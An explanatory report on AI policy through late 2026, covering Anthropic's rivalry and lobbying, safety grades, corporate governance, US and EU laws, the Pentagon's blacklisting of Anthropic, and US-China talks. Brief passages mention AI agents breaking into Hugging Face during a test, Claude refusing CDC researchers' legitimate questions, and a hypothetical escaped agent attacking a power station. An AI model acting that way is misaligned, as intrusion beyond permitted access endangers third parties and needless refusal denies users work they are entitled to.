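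AI developers have been slower to adopt restraint than paperwork. Anthropic says that it had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, the race started anyway, and Anthropic launched Claude the following March. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support for the appeal in Amodei's September essay. Google then released four new models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google may have trained them before the essay appeared, so the releases don't prove that it ignored the appeal, but they show no sign of a slowdown.

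Critics object that Anthropic added another competitor to the race to build AI. In Gan's model, a third developer raises the probability of catastrophe from 53 to 75 per cent. To offset this, that developer's good example would have to cut the risk by 29 per cent. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, makes a related complaint in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025). He accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincere, but thinks a company known for worrying about AI makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build it.

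Much depends on what would have happened without Anthropic. Its founders came from OpenAI, and some might have stayed and made it either faster or safer. Meta and xAI joined the race anyway, so the number of competitors might have been the same.

That reply was stronger when Anthropic was behind. Karpf considered it the leader by September 2026, and a leader can't say that it is merely keeping up. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz read the company's prospectus as saying that its central business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He also read it as ruling out a slowdown unless the rest of the industry slows down too. Anthropic unilaterally delayed its next model a month later, so it was willing to do at least somewhat more than he had concluded. But the plan to automate AI research is hard to reconcile with the idea that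 Anthropic reluctantly joined a race that others started.

Amodei's evidence that rivals take notice when recruits praise one of Anthropic's responsible practices also has a weakness. Mowshowitz points out that people who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered, and rivals may then overrate its importance. The practice could still spread, but the effect might fade once rivals noticed they were losing few recruits over it. Mowshowitz also believes that even the most careful company is not careful enough, and if he is right, a race to match it won't make AI safe.

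### Who would gain from regulation

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a different accusation in October 2025, writing that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or its largest firms, shapes regulation to its own advantage. On this view, Anthropic exaggerates the danger of AI so that governments will impose rules that only big companies can afford to follow.

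Albergotti, a technology journalist who has spent years judging corporate claims, thinks that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say. The 2023 pause pledge and the 2026 delay are also easier to explain if they are sincere. But a company's sincerity doesn't determine whether the rules it proposes are good, since even sincere people can propose rules that suit them. DuPont expected to profit from a limit on CFCs, and the limit still protected the ozone layer.

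The rules a developer proposes are better evidence than its motives. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a framework that would exempt small companies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that it would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

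If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 10 per cent of revenue at a growing developer that had just reached $500 million. It would take only about 0.15 per cent at Anthropic if revenue continued at the rate of the first half of 2026, when the company took in $16.3 billion. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that companies with many lawyers will end up writing the rules aimed at them. Freedom Bunker quotes him complaining that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could shut it down. A fee that rose with revenue could reduce the burden on smaller developers, and independent courts could help restrain those officials.

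Other parts of the proposal would hurt Anthropic more than its challengers. A waiting period would most hurt the company with the most capable new model and give everyone else time to catch up. Amodei also supports two measures that a company seeking protection would usually oppose: companies would remain liable for careless harm even when they had obeyed every safety rule, and states could pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas.

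Anthropic has not always taken that position. Its own draft bill leaked in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill would have overridden so much state law that passing no bill might have been as good. The draft is the strongest recent support for Sacks's suspicion, and a reason to watch what the company lobbies for as well as what its chief executive publishes. Tighter limits on chip sales to China, which Amodei also wants, would restrain some of Anthropic's rivals and support his argument that America has room to slow down.

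### What outside graders find

Several groups score AI companies on safety. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, published grades for eight companies. Its staff gathered evidence on 35 indicators, such as outside testing and whistleblower protection, and eight independent experts assigned the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, got a D or worse. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control.

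SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded companies' risk management in July 2025 and gave Anthropic 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their pledges to the White House. The average was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83. Eleven of the companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul commitment to publish safety policies by February 2025. METR had counted 12 published policies by December 2025.

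The graders mostly agree that Anthropic and OpenAI do better than Meta and xAI, but they disagree about Google DeepMind, which placed near the top in one ranking and below Meta in another. All the graders rely heavily on what companies publish, so they may underrate companies that disclose little and overrate those that disclose a lot. Rose distrusted figures for minor airline incidents for the same reason. The grades also predate the broken pledges and pauses of 2026. Evaluators who work inside the companies could eventually produce better grades if they are free to publish bad results.

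### Whether ownership matters

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This duty is hard to enforce. Under the law of Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders can sue over it, and they need at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth. A non-shareholder harmed by an AI system can seek damages but can't sue to make the company follow its purpose.

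OpenAI also has a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors and held about 26 per cent of the shares when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The foundation's safety committee can stop a release. Such power can fail in practice. In November 2023 the charity's board dismissed Altman. Nearly all of the employees threatened to leave, many of them with valuable shares at stake, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal right to remove him but couldn't run the company without its staff.

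Anthropic instead relies on a trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake and choose a majority of the directors, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which he thinks is better suited to ordinary governance than to AI safety.

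New shareholders therefore can't force Anthropic to hurry or to be more careful. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that shareholders can only trust the founders, although the company says in its prospectus that it cannot assure anyone it will achieve its purpose.

Even with protection from shareholders, Anthropic has to pay its bills. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. One agreement alone requires payments of $3.1 billion a month, or about $4.3 billion over a six-week delay. Anthropic can use that capacity to serve customers during a delay, but it has to keep finding customers, and better models are the surest way to attract them. A long pause would therefore be much harder to afford than a short one, regardless of who held the votes.

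Founders also control some ordinary companies. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders have about half of the votes at its parent, Alphabet. These founders could choose caution over profit. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended the talks in 2021. A company can also drop its public purpose quickly. xAI began as a public benefit corporation and gave up that status in 2024.

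In the Future of Life Institute's ranking, the companies with unusual corporate structures get better grades than Meta and xAI. The structures may not be the reason, because people who worry about AI are more likely to set them up. Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary company, scored nearly as well as OpenAI.

It may be years before Anthropic's trust is really tested. The founders lose their special share only if the group that holds it includes fewer than three of them for 90 days, and the transition then takes another 450 days. If AI starts to build its own successors as early as Amodei fears, the founders will still be in charge then.

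## What governments have done about AI

Governments can make every developer in their territory slow down at once, which no company can do. But they also buy AI for their armed forces and compete with each other, which gives them reasons to hurry. Their budgets are some evidence of whether they put safety or power first, and their choices when the two conflict are better evidence.

### What they pay for

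The US Defense Department asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026, including about $9.4 billion for drones and other uncrewed aircraft. By comparison, in 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the federal office that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, then called the AI Safety Institute and now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One Defense Department agreement with Anthropic, from July 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

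| | Military | Government safety institute | Civilian AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $13.4 billion requested for autonomous systems in 2026 | Up to $10 million in 2024 | Over $700 million a year from the National Science Foundation alone |
| United Kingdom | Over £4 billion for autonomous systems across several years | About £66 million a year | £2 billion across several years for a national AI plan |
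| European Commission | About €1 billion a year for defence research of every kind | No comparable figure | About €1 billion a year |
| China | No published figure | No published figure | A state investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion |

The columns are hard to compare. The American military figure is a budget request, mostly for aircraft that would be expensive even without AI. European countries run their own armed forces, so the Commission's budget leaves out most of their military spending. China publishes its total defence budget, about 1.8 trillion yuan in 2025, but not the share for AI. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated in 2021 that China's armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, but that estimate is too old to be much use now.

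Britain spends almost nine times as much on its AI safety institute as Congress allowed for the American one in 2024, from an economy about an eighth the size. Other American agencies pay for some safety research, but even if they spent ten times as much as the institute, the combined total would be less than 1 per cent of the funding request for autonomous systems.

Civilian AI depends less on governments, because companies already sell their models to hospitals and laboratories. Public money matters most for people who can't pay, such as patients with diseases that mainly affect poor countries. None of these figures measures how much of that money reaches them.

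### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an agreement on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. "Super intelligence" in the title is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

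The companies promised to monitor what their models can do, set up internal teams to do so, work with outside auditors, and have an independent committee supervise the teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House later announced deadlines, after a meeting on 3 December. The companies would hire their auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by that date.

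The accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, and in Gan's model audits alone don't slow a race. The accord gives nobody the power to block a dangerous AI system or fine a company that breaks its commitments. The companies choose and pay their own auditors, much as steamboat owners once paid their inspectors. The auditors may still find faults that the companies want to fix, but they have little power over a company that disagrees.

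*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the Trump administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In October, Trump set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI and keep America in the lead.

### Laws in force

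Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce severe risks, guard the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can test a model itself, order a company to withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover. At Anthropic's rate of revenue in the first half of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $1 billion.

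The EU has postponed other parts of the act, partly because the technical standards were late and partly because companies and some governments feared falling behind. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, were due in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027. Rules for AI inside products such as medical devices will follow in August 2028. The act also exempts systems that governments use only for military purposes or national security.

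In the United States, the binding rules come from individual states. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions about hiring or promotion, and has prohibited them from using AI that discriminates.

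California's law mostly makes companies keep their own promises, without setting a standard for those promises. A company can weaken its plan if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every 16 minutes in early 2026. The law is more useful for the information it gives the public and other governments than for its penalties.

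### What Congress has done

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the main proposals to regulate the most powerful models, although several companies had asked for binding rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws. Much of the disagreement is about overriding state laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reports on a similar House proposal from June. That proposal became a bill called the FRONTIER Act, and one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would let states keep stricter laws.

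Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. It covers systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could face fines of $20 million a day, about a fifth of Anthropic's daily revenue in early 2026. Fines that large would hurt a company, but one that expected to win a race might pay them for a while.

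The bill also has a large gap, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the bill would probably not have covered that break-in, which began during a test of an unreleased model.

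The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If every member votes, overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 more representatives and 11 more senators. AP expects some Republicans to help but notes that Trump dislikes anything that could hinder the industry (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

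Voters' demands on AI have mostly concerned effects they can see. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from higher electricity bills caused by data centres. Politicians gain less from making sure developers test their models properly, because voters can't see that testing as they can see their monthly electricity bills.

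### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave the company's reasons. The American government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person involved. He added that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, and that the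 department had turned down an offer to work together on making them more reliable.

The department said it did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which its spokesman called illegal, or to use weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). So the two sides disagreed less about these uses than about who should have the power to rule them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a think tank close to Trump, likewise argues that armed forces can't make plans that depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses.

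That argument is serious, because voters can remove a government and courts can restrain it, but nobody elected Anthropic. Still, a department that objects to a supplier's terms can buy from somebody else. Hegseth instead threatened that if Anthropic didn't give way by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would either label it a supply chain risk, a category meant for companies that might sabotage American systems, or use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

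Trump did not wait for the deadline. At 3:47 that afternoon he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any business with the company, and in March the department formally labelled it a risk under two different laws. Anthropic challenged both decisions, and the courts disagreed:

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
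|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk under the law | An adversary | Any person, even without hostile intent |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Struck down the label and the wider bans | Let the department exclude Anthropic from its own contracts |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's only justification for its three actions was a four-page memo written after two of them. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Anthropic could not access the department's systems after delivery or see whether the department was keeping to the limits.

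Two of the three D.C. Circuit judges thought the Department of War could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to work during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes some of the evidence, including an occasion when Claude refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That incident is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as Judge Lin noted, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic promptly worked to fix the problem.

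The result leaves the department free to keep Anthropic out of military contracts, while the California order still blocks the broader penalties (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

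The government's conduct makes it hard to believe that officials thought Claude was dangerous. The military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC. In August, officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model.

The dispute is therefore good evidence that a state can punish a developer's restraint. Anthropic says the label cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic could afford that, but a smaller company might have given in, and other developers were watching. In the earlier example where customers shun a careless developer, if a government penalty cut A's return from testing alone from 10 to 0, A would need to be 86 per cent confident that B would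 also test, up from 80 per cent.

Even Anthropic's limits did not protect everyone. The surveillance rule covers only Americans, and Amodei supported using AI for foreign intelligence in his statement. People in other countries had no say in the contract, although they were the most likely targets of the surveillance and the weapons.

### Whether China is racing

American officials often justify moving fast on AI by arguing that if the United States slows down, China will take the lead and the world will get powerful AI anyway, from a government that cares less about freedom. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

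Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risks, disputed this picture in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argued that there was little evidence that China's government was making an all-out push for superintelligence, and that American companies and officials who talk about a race to build it may help start one. He and Stephen Cave had warned in 2018 that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes rivals suspicious and makes cautious people look disloyal.

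China's published plans mostly support him. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, science, health care and public services, with 90 per cent adoption in key areas by 2030, but sets no date for AGI. In some respects, China also regulates its developers more tightly than the United States does. Since 2023, companies have had to register a chatbot and pass a security assessment before releasing it to the public. However, the rules partly serve censorship, since they require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and a model can pass the assessment and still be dangerous in other ways.

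Critics can reply that published plans prove little about secret ones, a difficulty American officials also faced during the missile gap. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has named AGI as his company's goal, and the head of Alibaba has said much the same about superintelligence. The Chinese government could take over their work at any time. China's armed forces also want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies, according to an Atlantic Council researcher quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

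The argument also depends on how long a slowdown lasts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. A six-week delay would use up a fifth of that lead, and a two-year delay would use up all of it unless China slowed down too. The loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to copy if American developers slowed down.

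The American government has not consistently acted on its warnings that losing the AI lead to China would be a disaster. It has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China under licence. If officials believed those warnings, restricting the sales would be an obvious way to gain time for safety without slowing any American company.

### Talks with China

On 25 September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the next meeting was due by November. The statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe nearly the same arrangement, though Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls it the "AI Dialogue".

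Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand, in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, that the meeting's aims included preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models and keeping human judgement in control. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. China's official news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control.

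VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included the military agreement. That makes it weaker than the agreement President Biden reached with Xi in November 2024, when the White House announced in writing that both leaders wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The newer agreement covers much more, but neither side has explained what counts as human involvement. For example, an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved but can hardly judge them.

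An incident channel is useful even between governments that distrust each other. If an AI agent escapes from an American company and attacks a Chinese power station, a quick warning could stop China from treating the attack as an act of war. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, though both continued to build missiles. A slowdown would need much more, including a way for each government to check what the other's developers are doing. Trump ruled out part of that at a summit in Shenzhen the same week, when he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

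### Summits for everyone's benefit

Governments have used the language of shared welfare at larger meetings from the start. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that AI should be developed for the good of all. About 60 countries signed a statement in Paris in February 2025 on AI for "people and the planet", but the United States and Britain refused. The motto of a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was "welfare for all, happiness of all", and more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration.

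None of these declarations is binding. Those with more signatories contained weaker commitments, which probably helps explain why so many governments signed in New Delhi. The meetings did produce some useful public goods. Britain announced its safety institute around the time of the first meeting, and countries there commissioned a free international scientific report on AI risks.

The closest thing to a binding result came from outside the summits, when the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. Governments that ratify the treaty must ensure that AI systems respect human rights and democracy, but it excludes national defence and lets them exempt activities that protect national security. It would therefore do little about the uses that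 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over.
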